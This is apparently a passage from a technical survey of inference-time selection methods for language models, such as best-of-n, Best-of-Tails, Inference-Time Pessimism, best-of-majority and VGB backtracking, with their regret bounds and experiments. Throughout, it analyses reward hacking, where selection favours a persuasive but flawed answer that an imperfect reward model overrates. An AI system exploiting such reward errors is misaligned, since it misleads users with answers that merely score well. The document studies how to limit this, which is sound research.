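The best selection strength may depend on the prompt. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) proposes a rule that adjusts to the distribution of scores near the maximum. Hsu, Lei and Chen assume that scores lie between 0 and 1 and that the probability of a score within u of the maximum is about u^(1/κ). If κ is 10, a heavy tail in their terms, 63 percent of responses score above 0.99. If κ is 0.5, a light tail, only one response in 10,000 does.

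They analyse an upper bound on regret in these two extremes. With a light tail, high-scoring responses are rare and exponential weights are better at picking them out. With a heavy tail, exponential weights distort the distribution for little gain and linear weights are safer. Best-of-Tails therefore weights each candidate by

[1 + (α − 1) · r(y)/β]^(1/(α − 1))

which is close to exp(r(y)/β) when α is near 1 and is linear in the score when α is 2. For each prompt, the algorithm estimates κ from the gaps between the highest scores, using a standard method called the Hill estimator, and then chooses a larger α for a larger κ.

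Hsu and colleagues tested the rule with up to 1024 draws on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, using three base models and four reward models. Best-of-n and soft best-of-n typically gained accuracy at first and then lost it. Inference-Time Pessimism avoided the decline but stopped improving early. Best-of-Tails also avoided the decline and reached a higher peak accuracy than Inference-Time Pessimism. The results were similar on a chat task where another reward model stood in for the true reward.

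However, the published formulas omit λ, the shift that makes the χ² rule selective. Hsu and colleagues write the rule's weights as r(y)/β, which don't depend on β after normalisation. In the running example, these weights give a mean true reward of 0.44, compared with 0.80 for the rule with the shift. If the baseline in the experiments also omits the shift, that could partly explain why it stopped improving early.

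Hsu and colleagues caution that the estimate of κ can be noisy with fewer than 50 draws, and that their formula for choosing α is a heuristic that can be unreliable when the score distribution has several peaks. The approach also infers risk from the shape of the score distribution, which can be the same whether the reward model is right or wrong about its top responses.

### Temper and tilt

Wang and colleagues add a second dial to the tilted distribution. Their target is proportional to

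π₀(y)ᵃ · exp(b · r(y))

With a = 1, this is the usual tilted distribution. With a > 1, it favours responses that are likely under the base model, so a rare response needs a much higher score to be as probable as a common one. The rule therefore requires likelihoods. To choose a and b, Wang and colleagues also use the true rewards of responses to a small set of calibration prompts, which goes beyond black-box access to the two models.

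They first tested the rule on ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice questions with images, using an artificial reward model whose accuracy they could control. The base model answered 63.4 percent of the questions correctly when sampled and 66.1 percent when it always gave its most likely answer. After calibration on 200 questions, the combined rule generally did better than the base model or the reward model alone. It relied less on the reward model's scores as they became less accurate. When the reward model's accuracy was below about 40 percent, roughly the level of random guessing, calibration made b negative, so the rule treated a high score as evidence against an answer.

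In a second test, Wang and colleagues pooled four small language models to answer GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. One model generated up to 200 candidates, and all four scored them by average log-likelihood per token. The benefit depended on which model generated the candidates. With Gemma-3-1B, accuracy was 43.7 percent for single draws, 59.4 percent for the best-performing version of best-of-n, and 62.8 percent for the candidate with the highest calibrated score. With Phi-3.5-mini, the strongest of the four, the figures were 81.5, 84.5 and 84.3 percent. They ran these experiments on a single desktop GPU and describe the range of the experiments as narrow.

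### The rules in the running example

The table compares the targets that the rules approach with unlimited draws, along with best-of-n at its best n. The last column shows the results if the persuasive answer has no flaws and a true reward of 1, as its score indicates.

| Rule | Ordinary | Good | Persuasive | Mean true reward | Same, if the persuasive answer is worth 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
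| Best-of-19 | 0.109 | 0.717 | 0.174 | 0.678 | 0.852 |
| Best-of-n, unlimited draws | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Soft best-of-n, β = 0.12 | 0.046 | 0.775 | 0.178 | 0.712 | 0.890 |
| Inference-Time Pessimism, β = 0.05 | 0 | 0.891 | 0.109 | 0.802 | 0.911 |
| Random choice from the top tenth | 0 | 0.900 | 0.100 | 0.810 | 0.910 |
| Temper and tilt, a = 2, b = 15 | 0.009 | 0.948 | 0.042 | 0.856 | 0.899 |

Inference-Time Pessimism and the top-tenth rule beat best-of-19 in both cases, because they never return the ordinary answer and limit how often they return the persuasive one. But if the scores are right, the same limit keeps them from matching best-of-n with unlimited draws. Temper and tilt does best when the persuasive answer is flawed, because in this example the worst answer is also the rarest.

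These rules limit reward hacking only at a suitable strength. The top-1/M rule with M = 100 and Inference-Time Pessimism with β at 0.001 or less always return the persuasive answer, as best-of-n does when n goes to infinity.

### Experiments with Inference-Time Pessimism

Huang and colleagues compared their algorithm with best-of-n on GSM8K, the harder competition problems in MATH, and mathematics and chemistry questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. For each prompt and base model, they generated 20,000 responses and simulated both methods by repeatedly drawing subsets of them. They used the same draws to estimate λ and to choose the final response, although the theory calls for separate batches.

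With the weakest reward model on GSM8K, best-of-n's accuracy rose and then fell as n grew, while its mean score kept rising. Inference-Time Pessimism with a tuned β improved steadily in accuracy. At a fixed budget, a larger β reduced the number of draws the algorithm needed before accepting one.

The table shows the percentage lift in accuracy over one base model, Phi-3-Mini, with n = 8,192. The reward models are listed from smallest to largest.

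| Task | Method | OASST (1.4B) | Gemma-RM (2B) | Llama-RM (3B) | ARMO-RM (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Pessimism | 0.87 ± 0.94 | 5.61 ± 0.92 | 12.03 ± 0.90 | 12.44 ± 0.88 |
| GSM8K | Best-of-n | −5.61 ± 1.13 | 4.10 ± 1.08 | 12.12 ± 0.95 | 13.12 ± 0.96 |
| MMLU | Pessimism | −0.71 ± 4.76 | 14.29 ± 5.24 | 24.48 ± 5.55 | 21.12 ± 5.58 |
| MMLU | Best-of-n | −5.61 ± 5.50 | 7.57 ± 6.05 | 25.41 ± 6.10 | 16.20 ± 6.42 |
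| MATH | Pessimism | 3.41 ± 3.84 | 18.36 ± 4.02 | 41.47 ± 4.30 | 26.72 ± 3.98 |
| MATH | Best-of-n | 3.32 ± 3.98 | 15.36 ± 4.27 | 41.74 ± 4.35 | 21.72 ± 4.19 |

Inference-Time Pessimism has a higher average than best-of-n in eight of the twelve comparisons. The clearest difference is on GSM8K with OASST, the only comparison in which the margins don't overlap. There, best-of-n did worse than the base model, while Inference-Time Pessimism did slightly better. With ARMO-RM, the strongest reward model on this task, best-of-n was slightly ahead. Huang and colleagues note that many of the differences are not statistically significant.

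The comparison also favours their algorithm, because they report it with the best β for each case but fix n at 8,192 for best-of-n. This fairly tests what happens when a developer draws too many responses, but not which method is better when both are well tuned. Sriraman and Block interpret the same experiments as showing that best-of-n with a tuned n was usually either more accurate or needed fewer draws.

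Huang and colleagues suspect that the differences are small because every answer in these tasks is either right or wrong. A comparator that returns only correct answers, in the same proportions as the base model, has the same density ratio on all of them. Average and uniform coverage are then equal, so by their theory best-of-n with a well-chosen n should already be close to optimal. They expect their algorithm to have a larger advantage under finer measures of quality, such as whether each step of a proof is correct, but leave that test to future work.

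## How many samples are needed and how to choose the number

A developer who uses best-of-n can set n too low or too high. In the running example, 29 draws give a 95 percent chance of at least one good answer, but also a 25 percent chance of at least one flawed answer, which best-of-n then returns. The base model's coverage sets a minimum number of draws for any selection rule, even one with a perfect reward model. The reward model's errors determine how many more draws are worth making.

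### Imitating a target distribution

Imitating a comparator π⋆ that the algorithm already knows is easier than alignment. The algorithm draws n responses from the base model and returns one of them. In *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling*, Block and Polyanskiy studied how many draws it needs to bring the output's distribution within a total variation distance δ of π⋆.

The method they analyse is rejection sampling, which goes back to John von Neumann in 1951 and is also the last step of Inference-Time Pessimism. With M at least as large as the comparator's largest density ratio, it accepts each draw with probability w(y)/M. The chance of drawing and accepting a particular response y is

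π₀(y) · w(y) / M = π⋆(y) / M

so accepted responses follow π⋆ exactly. Each draw has a 1/M chance of acceptance, and the chance of rejecting all n is at most e^(−n/M). About M · log(1/δ) draws therefore suffice.

If the largest density ratio is enormous, the algorithm can imitate the closest distribution whose ratio never exceeds a smaller M. That distribution lies at a distance of E_M from the comparator, so the total error is at most

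E_M(π⋆) + e^(−n/M)

No selection rule using n draws can achieve an error below E_M with M = n, so the number of draws needed is, up to a logarithmic factor, the smallest M at which E_M falls below the permitted error.

An analyst may know only a cruder measure of the distance between the two distributions. Block and Polyanskiy prove that, ignoring logarithmic factors, χ²/δ draws suffice for any target with a given χ²-divergence, and exp(KL/δ) draws for any target with a given KL divergence. They also show that some targets require about this many when δ is small. A limit on total variation distance alone gives no such guarantee, because the target could put probability on responses that the base model never gives.

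These formulas can greatly overstate the number of draws needed for a particular target. In the running example, the comparator has a χ²-divergence of 9 and a KL divergence of log 10. For δ = 0.1, the χ² formula gives 90 draws and the KL formula gives 10 billion, but 22 are enough. The earlier comparator that copies the base model 99 percent of the time and otherwise gives a one-in-a-million response has a χ²-divergence of about 100, so the χ² formula gives 5,000 draws for δ = 0.02. One draw is enough, since the base model is already within 0.01 of this comparator.

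A real alignment algorithm can't run von Neumann's method on the comparator, because it doesn't know the comparator's density ratios. Sriraman and Block use the method only inside a proof. Given the same n draws, best-of-n returns a response that scores at least as high as the one the rejection sampler would return. Best-of-n therefore has at least as high a win rate under the reward model's ranking. Switching between that ranking and the true one adds an error for each distribution, and the result, up to a constant factor, is

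Win-rate regret ≤ (M + n) · ε_pw + E_M(π⋆) + e^(−n/M)

for any M. More draws shrink the last term but increase the one that contains the pairwise error.

### The number of queries that low regret requires

Sriraman and Block also prove that many draws can be necessary even with a perfect reward model. For any M of at least 2 and any target regret below ½, there is a case with E_M = 0 in which every algorithm needs a number of draws roughly proportional to M.

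A simple case gives the same dependence on M. Suppose the base model gives a good answer with probability 1/M and an ordinary one otherwise, and the comparator always gives the good answer. Returning the ordinary answer lowers the win rate by exactly ½, so the argument that gave 0.6 × 0.9ⁿ in the running example now gives

Win-rate regret ≥ ½ · (1 − 1/M)ⁿ

With M = 10, reducing the regret to 0.05 takes at least 22 draws.

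Huang and colleagues prove a different lower bound, for regret in mean true reward. For any permitted reward error ε of at most ¼ and any number of queries n up to about 1/ε, there is a case with rewards between 0 and 1 in which every algorithm that makes n queries has a regret of at least about 1/n, ignoring logarithmic factors. The comparator's average coverage in this case is bounded by a constant, again up to logarithmic factors, so the regret isn't due to large coverage.

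To see how a regret of 1/n can arise, suppose one answer has a reward of 1 and all others have a reward of 0. The base model gives the rewarded answer once in 10,000 draws, and the comparator gives it once in 100, so the comparator's average coverage is just under 2. With n = 50 draws from the base model, the rewarded answer appears at most 0.5 percent of the time. A selection rule therefore earns at most 0.005 on average, while the comparator earns 0.01. The rule's regret is at least 0.005, or 1/(4n), even if the scores are perfect.

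Any algorithm that achieves the best possible regret, √(C · ε²), therefore needs at least about 1/ε queries. Inference-Time Pessimism achieves this regret with about √C · R/ε queries, where R is the highest possible reward, so no algorithm with the same regret can improve on its dependence on ε.

Best-of-n needs fewer draws but has a weaker guarantee. Huang and colleagues show that, once n is at least a constant times C · log(R/ε), best-of-n satisfies, up to a constant factor,

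Regret ≤ R · C · log(R/ε) / n + √(n · ε²)

The first term is the loss from not finding a response as good as the comparator's, and the second is the loss from relying on scores that may be wrong. The value of n that balances them is proportional to (R · C/ε)^(2/3), ignoring the logarithm. The table compares the two methods for R = 1 and C = 10, without constants or logarithms.

| Reward error ε | Method | Draws | Regret bound |
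|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Best-of-n | 100 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | Inference-Time Pessimism | 316 | 0.03 |
| 0.001 | Best-of-n | 464 | 0.02 |
| 0.001 | Inference-Time Pessimism | 3,162 | 0.003 |

Both methods need more draws when the reward model is better, because accurate scores make it worthwhile to search for rarer responses. Best-of-n can't match the lower regret of Inference-Time Pessimism by drawing as many responses, because the second term of its regret bound would grow. The exception is when the comparator has a modest uniform coverage C∞, since best-of-n with about C∞ · log(R/ε) draws then has a regret of at most √(C∞ · ε²), up to a logarithmic factor.

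### Submitting several answers

Some tasks allow more than one attempt. For example, a programmer can run several candidate programs through a test suite and keep whichever passes. Benchmarks measure success on such tasks with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k submitted answers is correct. *Best-of-Majority* (Di, Ji and colleagues, 2026) studies algorithms that draw n responses and submit up to k of them, with regret determined by the best one submitted.

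They assume that exactly one response has the highest true reward, which is 1, and that the reward model's error on this response is ε_opt. The comparator always gives this response, so its coverage C is 1 divided by the response's probability under the base model. If C is at least 2k, then for every algorithm there is a case with a regret of at least a constant times

ε_opt + √(C · ε² / k)

Submitting four times as many responses halves the second term but doesn't reduce ε_opt. If the reward model gives the best response too low a score, k other responses may still rank above it.

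Di and colleagues then show that two common methods can fail:

- **Majority voting** submits the k most frequent answers. If k wrong answers are each more common than the right one, it eventually submits only wrong answers, however large n is. Weighting the frequencies by a perfect reward model's scores doesn't prevent this if the wrong answers are common enough.
- **Best-of-n** submits the k answers with the highest scores. Its worst-case regret stays above a constant if n is at most C. With more draws, it is at least proportional to √(n · ε²/k), up to a constant limit, so it grows with n.

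When n is close to C, the lower bound for best-of-n is about as low as the lower bound for all algorithms. But nobody has proved that best-of-n achieves this bound for k greater than 1, and Di and colleagues conjecture that such a proof may be impossible.

An alternative, best-of-majority, discards every answer that makes up less than a fraction α of the draws, then submits the k highest-scoring answers that remain. With α = 3/(4C) and a number of draws proportional to C up to logarithmic factors, it matches the lower bound that holds for all algorithms.

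A reward model with a small squared error can't have large errors on many common responses at once. If all k submitted responses have a base probability of at least α, their squared errors add up to at most ε²/α, so at least one response has an error no larger than √(ε²/(αk)). Best-of-n lacks this guarantee because its k submissions may all be rare.

In the running example, C = 10 gives α = 0.075. With enough draws, best-of-majority discards the persuasive but flawed answer, which makes up 1 percent of responses, and returns the good one even with k = 1. But if that persuasive answer were the best response, C would be 100 and the correct threshold would be 0.0075. The developer therefore needs some idea of how rare the best answer is. The method also works only when answers recur, so Di and colleagues grouped mathematical solutions by final answer in their experiments.

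The test used the language model Qwen3-4B and a 7-billion-parameter reward model for mathematics. This table gives the percentage of the 500 competition problems in MATH-500 that were solved with 500 draws per problem.

| Method | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 83.6 | 88.8 | 90.0 |
| Majority voting | 86.4 | 88.4 | 90.0 |
| Best-of-majority, α = 0.005 | 86.8 | 89.6 | 90.2 |
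| Best-of-majority, α = 0.015 | 87.4 | 89.4 | 89.8 |

Best-of-majority clearly beat best-of-n when only one answer counted, but at α = 0.005 it solved just two more problems than majority voting. Majority voting did well here despite its poor worst-case guarantee, presumably because the most common answer was usually right. On AIME24, a harder set of competition problems, best-of-n tended to get worse as n rose from 100 to 2,000. Best-of-majority did not decline significantly, and it beat both other methods from 200 samples onward.

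### Why scores do not reveal the best n

The best n for a single answer depends on where the reward model is wrong. In the running example, best-of-n does best with 19 draws. If the flawed answer were a tenth as likely, with the remaining probability added to the ordinary answer, the best n would be 40. If the persuasive answer deserved its score, the best n would have no upper limit, even though the scores would be the same.

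The regret bounds don't solve this problem either, because they depend on C and ε. Even with the correct values for the running example, the balancing formula for best-of-n gives 22 draws without the logarithm and 38 with it, and both numbers omit an unspecified constant.

A developer therefore needs some information about true reward. One option is to measure it for every sampled response, as Khalaf and colleagues do with HedgeTune, an algorithm that looks for the setting at which mean true reward peaks. It can tune best-of-n and other methods, including their own Best-of-Poisson, which makes the number of draws random. Schweisthal and colleagues point out that HedgeTune requires a true reward for every candidate and doesn't quantify the uncertainty in its choice.

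True rewards for every candidate are easy to obtain if a program can check the answers, as in arithmetic. If people had to judge each response instead, HedgeTune would need two million judgments for 4,000 prompts with 500 responses each.

### Estimating each n from logged rewards

Schweisthal and colleagues need only the one logged reward per prompt. Their estimator, BoN-DR, combines these rewards with a reward predictor g(y), which may be imperfect. For a logged response y with observed reward z, it computes

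(mean of g over best-of-n winners) + wₙ(y) · (z − g(y))

and averages the result over the log. Here wₙ(y) is the density ratio of best-of-n, which fresh draws are enough to estimate because it depends only on the response's score rank.

The correction term makes the estimate right on average even if the predictor is wrong. Suppose a developer uses the scores in the running example as predictions. For best-of-19, the first term is then the mean score, 0.852. The correction is zero for ordinary and good answers. For a flawed answer it is 17.4 × (0 − 1), and 1 percent of logged responses are flawed, so the average correction is −0.174. The total is 0.678, the mean true reward.

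The same calculation shows why the estimate can be noisy. A log of 100 responses has a 37 percent chance of containing no flawed answer, and the estimate would then stay at 0.852.

To estimate both terms, the developer draws one pool of extra responses for each logged prompt and reuses it for every n. Suppose the pool and the logged response total four responses, all with different scores. For n = 2, there are six possible pairs. The highest-scoring response has the higher score in three of them, the second in two and the third in one, so their predictions get weights of 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6. For n = 3, the top two get weights of 3/4 and 1/4. A formula gives the weights without listing every group.

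A similar count estimates the density ratio. When no responses repeat, the estimate is n times the fraction of groups of n − 1 extra draws in which every response scores below the logged one. It is unbiased if the pool has at least n − 1 extra draws. Inserting estimated ranks into the formula for wₙ instead would generally bias the estimate.

Schweisthal and colleagues propose two ways to choose n from a fixed list of candidates:

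- **Value Maximization** chooses the n with the highest estimated mean true reward.
- **Safe Improvement** estimates how much each n improves on a single draw, computes a lower confidence bound for each improvement, and chooses the n with the highest bound. If no bound is positive, it chooses n = 1.

The confidence bounds are set to hold for all candidates at once, because at least one of many noisy estimates is likely to be too high. As the log grows, the mean true reward under both rules approaches the best among the candidates. With 95 percent confidence bounds and a large log, Safe Improvement also has at most about a 5 percent chance of doing worse than a single draw. This guarantee covers the average over prompts, so some individual prompts may still get worse answers.

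### The GSM8K experiment

Schweisthal and colleagues tested these methods on GSM8K with three base models and two reward models. They stored 512 responses to every question and checked whether each was correct. They used 3,500 training questions to fit the reward predictor and the other 3,973 to simulate a log. In each repetition, they revealed whether one randomly chosen response per question was correct and used the remaining responses as the pool. They allowed n to be any power of two from 1 to 256 and measured how well the chosen n worked on the 1,319 test questions.

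BoN-DR was compared with two simpler estimators. The plug-in estimator uses only the predictor, without the correction term. BoN-IPW omits the predictor and averages wₙ(y) · z. At n = 256, the confidence intervals of BoN-IPW were 1.7 to 5.5 times as wide as those of BoN-DR. The plug-in estimator's intervals never contained the true accuracy, because they were very narrow and centred on a biased estimate.

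But the plug-in estimator had the smallest root-mean-square error at n = 256 in all six combinations of models, ranging from 1.3 to 9.7 percentage points, compared with 4.0 to 10.2 for BoN-DR. At such a large n, only logged responses ranked near the top receive much weight, so the 3,973 entries carry about as much information as 25 equally weighted ones. BoN-DR's nominal 95 percent intervals also contained the true accuracy only 75 to 90 percent of the time.

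The table shows the average change in test accuracy from a single draw, in percentage points. The figures in brackets give the percentage of 100 repetitions in which accuracy fell. The last two columns use BoN-DR.

| Reward model | Base model | Plug-in estimate | Value Maximization | Safe Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | Gemma-2-2B | 4.84 (0) | 4.51 (0) | 3.98 (0) |
| OASST | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.33 (0) | −0.09 (53) | −0.05 (12) |
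| OASST | Qwen3.5-4B | −0.28 (100) | −0.82 (73) | −0.19 (14) |
| Skywork | Gemma-2-2B | 23.71 (0) | 22.91 (0) | 20.57 (0) |
| Skywork | Llama-3.2-3B | 15.92 (0) | 15.07 (0) | 14.12 (0) |
| Skywork | Qwen3.5-4B | 3.11 (0) | 2.91 (0) | 2.23 (0) |

The hardest case is Qwen3.5-4B with OASST, where a single draw is the best choice. Always using n = 256 lowered accuracy by 1.50 points. Value Maximization often chose a harmful n, while Safe Improvement usually chose n = 1. Safe Improvement still caused harm in 14 percent of repetitions, more than the limit guaranteed for a very large log. Adding n = 512 to the candidates raised that rate to 33 percent. A developer should therefore leave out values of n for which the log contains little information.

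Safe Improvement gives up some accuracy when the reward model is good, as the Skywork results show. The plug-in estimate led to a better average result than Value Maximization in all six rows and than Safe Improvement in five. However, Schweisthal and colleagues deliberately gave the plug-in estimate a favourable predictor, fitted to questions with known answers.

A synthetic test used a worse predictor. Both the predictor and the reward model overrated a small group of rare, poor responses. Choosing n with the plug-in estimate lowered mean true reward by 0.380 on a scale from 0 to 1. Value Maximization with BoN-DR raised mean true reward by 0.069, close to the maximum possible gain of 0.071.

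Collecting the pool can take a lot of compute even though the rewards are already available. Considering values of n up to 256 on a log of 3,973 prompts requires at least 255 extra responses per prompt, or about a million in total. The two rules also don't account for the compute needed to use the chosen n afterward, so they may select 256 draws over 8 for a tiny gain in accuracy.

### Varying the number of draws

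A fixed n gives every prompt the same number of draws, although some prompts need more than others. Suppose the base model answers one question correctly half the time and another 5 percent of the time, and the reward model always recognises a correct answer. With 10 draws each, the chance of finding no correct answer is 0.1 percent for the easy question and 60 percent for the hard one. Moving five draws from the easy question to the hard one changes these to 3 and 46 percent, so the average failure rate falls from 30 to 25 percent. Schweisthal and colleagues mention AdaBoN, a 2025 method that divides a fixed budget among prompts adaptively, and suggest that their own per-prompt estimates could also help a developer learn a different n for each prompt.

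An algorithm can also decide when to stop as it draws samples. The simplest rule, which Beirami and colleagues compared with best-of-n, stops at the first response that reaches a fixed score. In the running example, a threshold of 0.9 takes 9.1 draws on average and returns the good answer 10 times out of 11. Its mean true reward is 0.82, higher than best-of-n achieves with any n. But with a threshold of 0.95, the rule rejects every good answer, takes 100 draws on average, and always returns the flawed one. The developer has to choose a threshold instead of n, and can't tell from the scores which threshold is safe.

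## What the abstraction leaves out about the base model

The sample-and-evaluate framework reduces the base model to a source of complete responses to one fixed prompt. Real language models generate text one token at a time, take longer to produce longer responses, change their behaviour when the prompt changes, and compute internal representations that a developer with access to the parameters can read. An algorithm that uses any of these properties can avoid some, but not all, of the limits proved for black-box selection.

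### Extending a response token by token

A program can stop a language model after any token, examine the unfinished text, and continue it or go back. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies how much this helps. Its algorithms send a partial response to the base model and receive one next token, and their efficiency is measured by the average number of these calls. The algorithms can also use a process verifier, which takes a partial response and reports whether any continuation would satisfy a given requirement. Best-of-n needs only a reward model that scores finished responses.

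In the simplest example, the base model writes a string of H bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the only acceptable string is all zeros. An algorithm that generates whole strings until one is acceptable needs 2ᴴ attempts on average, each of H tokens. An algorithm that checks each bit with the process verifier, and redraws only that bit until the verifier accepts it, needs an average of two calls per bit.

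| Length H | Tokens needed with whole strings | Tokens needed with checks after each bit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,240 | 20 |
| 20 | about 21 million | 40 |
| 50 | about 56 quadrillion | 100 |

A wrong bit costs the guided algorithm one token, but it costs the other algorithm the entire string.

The guided algorithm avoids the earlier lower bound on the number of draws because it builds its response from pieces instead of drawing complete responses. An algorithm that returns one of n complete draws can make a response at most n times more likely than it is under the base model. With H = 20, the guided algorithm makes the all-zero string about a million times more likely while generating only as many tokens as two complete strings contain.

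The same thing happens on a smaller scale in the running example. Suppose the good answer, which has probability 0.10, consists of an opening with probability 0.2 and an equally long ending that follows this opening half the time. Getting the good answer by drawing whole answers takes 10 draws on average. A program that can recognise the right opening needs an average of five openings and two endings, which is as much text as 3.5 whole answers.

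*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) expresses the difference in terms of coverage. The compute needed to sample whole responses depends on the largest density ratio of any complete response, while the compute needed for guided extension depends on the largest density ratio of any single step (a token or a short block of tokens). Even if no step's ratio exceeds 2, the ratio for a complete response of H steps can reach 2ᴴ.

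### Guiding each step with a value function

Sampling with a yes-or-no process verifier can produce an acceptable response, but it may distort the probabilities of the acceptable responses. Botta and colleagues illustrate this with strings of bits that must contain at least one 0. At length two, the acceptable strings are 00, 01 and 10, and a fair sampler would return each a third of the time. The process verifier accepts either bit at the first position, since a 0 can still follow a 1. Half of the strings therefore start with 1, and these must end in 0 because the verifier rejects a second 1. The algorithm returns 10 half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time.

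A value function avoids this distortion because it gives a number instead of a yes or no. Let τ(y) be a weight for each complete response, and suppose an algorithm wants to sample from the distribution proportional to π₀(y) · τ(y). For the exponentially tilted distribution, the weight is exp(r(y)/β). The value V(s) of a partial response s is the mean weight of the finished response when the base model completes s on its own. The algorithm then chooses each next token t with probability

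π₀(t | s) · V(s, t) / V(s)

These probabilities add up to 1 because the value of s is the average of the values one token later. When they are multiplied over a whole response, each intermediate value appears once in a numerator and once in the next denominator, so it cancels. The only values left are the final weight τ(y) and the value of the empty response, which is the normalising constant, so the response has exactly the intended probability.

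For the two-bit strings, a first bit of 0 has value 1, because every completion is acceptable, and a first bit of 1 has value ½. The algorithm therefore starts with 0 two-thirds of the time, and all three acceptable strings are equally likely.

### Partial responses do not help without guidance

Botta and colleagues also prove that generating text step by step can be as slow as guessing whole responses if the algorithm has no information about where a partial response leads. The base model in their proof contains a secret string of H − 1 bits. It generates the first H − 1 bits at random, then sets the last bit so that the total number of 1s is odd unless the earlier bits match the secret string. The algorithm must produce a string that the base model can generate and that has an even number of 1s, so it has to find the secret string.

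Querying the base model with a prefix of H − 1 bits rules out one candidate, while querying it with a shorter prefix reveals nothing because the next bit is always random. Botta and colleagues give a lower bound of 2ᴴ⁻¹ queries. Trying the candidates in random order takes about half that many on average, which is still exponential in H.

The process verifier would not solve this problem either. It is defined to check only whether a continuation that meets the requirement exists, not whether the base model would generate it, and any prefix can be continued to a string with an even number of 1s. The value function does reflect what the base model would generate, because it averages over the base model's completions. In this example the value function is zero for any prefix that departs from the secret string, so the algorithm could find the string in about 2H steps.

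Computing such values can be very hard. Botta and colleagues show that producing an acceptable string can be NP-hard even if every bit is random and checking a finished string is quick. In their example, the task is to choose whole numbers from a list that add up to a given total. An exact value function would solve this problem step by step, so no fast general method can compute one unless P equals NP. Developers instead train an approximate value function on completions from the base model. This training takes many draws, which aren't included in the number counted for generating any one response.

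### How small errors add up

A learned value function makes errors, and an algorithm that relies on it at every step can accumulate them. Rohatgi and colleagues give an example in which the base model generates random strings of the letters a, b and c, and the algorithm must sample uniformly from the strings without a c. The learned value is too high by a factor of 1 + ε whenever the latest letter is a, and correct otherwise.

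With ε = 0.1, the algorithm chooses the letter *a* 52.4 percent of the time instead of 50 percent. This bias is hard to notice over 10 letters, where the total variation distance from the intended distribution is about 0.06, but over 1,000 letters the distance grows to about 0.55. All the strings are still acceptable, so the error matters only to a developer who cares about the mix of responses.

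In the other example, errors in the learned value function also lower the reward. The base model writes H random bits, the reward is the fraction of 1s, and β is 1/H. Under the tilted distribution, each bit is 1 with probability 0.73. The learned value function gives each partial response the correct value for the text before its latest bit. It therefore gives 0 and 1 the same value at every step, and the algorithm chooses between them at random. The mean reward is 0.5 instead of 0.73, although each value is wrong by less than a factor of two.

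### Backtracking

The delayed values still contain useful information, since they show whether the previous bit was a good choice. An algorithm can use this information if it is able to delete text. The one that Rohatgi and colleagues propose, VGB, moves up and down a tree of partial responses. From a partial response s, it repeats the following step:

1. With probability ½, stay at s.
2. Otherwise, either add a token t or delete the last one. The weight of adding t is π₀(t | s) · V̂(s, t), and the weight of deleting is V̂(s), where V̂ is the learned value function.

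In the example with delayed values, VGB adds zeros and ones equally often but is more likely to delete a final 0 than a final 1. When it moves from an unfinished string, it deletes the last bit about 65 percent of the time if that bit is 0 and about 41 percent of the time if it is 1. Otherwise it adds a bit.

Rohatgi and colleagues adapted VGB from a 1989 algorithm by Alistair Sinclair and Mark Jerrum for sampling with approximate counts. They prove that VGB comes as close as desired to the target distribution if the weights of finished responses are exact and every other value is correct to within a fixed factor. Errors in the partial values then affect the running time but not the final distribution. Including restarts for runs that end on an unfinished response, the number of steps grows roughly as H³, and a small change reduces this to H². For 100 tokens, H³ is a million, which is a lot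 of computation for a short text but far less than 2¹⁰⁰.

A learned value function may be badly wrong on some partial responses, so assuming a bound on its error at every one is a strong assumption. Rohatgi and colleagues also prove a weaker guarantee that only requires the value function to be accurate on average over partial responses from the target distribution. VGB then covers most of the target's responses reasonably well, and applying best-of-n to its output can achieve low regret, but the required number of steps rises to about H⁵.

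When a reward model scores whole responses, a small average squared error on the base model's own outputs is enough for the regret bounds described earlier. This standard measure of reward error is not enough for process verifiers, which score partial responses. Rohatgi and colleagues show that no efficient algorithm can rely only on a small average error on the base model's text, or even on a small mean squared error in the logarithms of the values.

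Rohatgi and colleagues tested VGB with trained value functions. In one task, a small language model completed strings of brackets so that every bracket was matched. With a similar number of queries to the base model, no setting of either of two common blockwise methods beat VGB on both accuracy and diversity. In another task, the language model Qwen-2.5-0.5B wrote test cases for a Python function. VGB came closer to the correct distribution of lengths than guided extension without backtracking, with an error of 69.8 instead of 92.2 (standard errors 8.0 and 6.6). It did slightly worse on the distribution of data types, but the difference was small relative to the uncertainty. Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge that most of the benefits require more computation. Their implementation stops at the first finished response, which is faster than the procedure they analyse but can bias the result.

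Botta and colleagues use a simpler form of backtracking. When a trained verifier rejects the text so far, the program deletes the last few tokens and replaces them with the base model's most likely ones. They chose likely tokens because the base model makes more mistakes after unusual text. With the code model CodeLlama, this method improved accuracy and diversity and reduced computation on a similar task of writing Python test cases.

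### What one query costs

Query complexity ignores the length of a response, so a method that abandons bad responses early has the same query complexity as one that finishes them all. Suppose each full response has 500 tokens and a program can recognise a bad one after 50. If nine out of ten candidates are bad, best-of-10 generates 5,000 tokens and a program that stops the bad ones early generates 950, but both count as ten draws.

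A query also combines generating a response with evaluating it, and the two can require very different amounts of resources. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) count them separately in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* They point out that feedback from human labelers or formal proof checkers is often slow or expensive, so a developer may be willing to generate many more responses if that means evaluating fewer.

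Length matters most when a model reasons in writing before it answers. Suppose a puzzle requires 20 successive choices between two options, and each choice depends on the result of the one before. If a model can only guess when it answers immediately, it would be right about once in a million attempts. If it writes out its work and makes each choice correctly 98 percent of the time, it would solve the whole puzzle 67 percent of the time (0.98²⁰).

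If the immediate answer takes 20 tokens and the written solution takes 500, one written solution uses as many tokens as 25 immediate answers. The chance that at least one of those 25 is correct is about 0.002 percent, so best-of-n over immediate answers can't match the written solution at this token budget, even with a perfect reward model. Comparing the two at equal n would be misleading, because it would treat a long solution and a short answer as using the same number of tokens.

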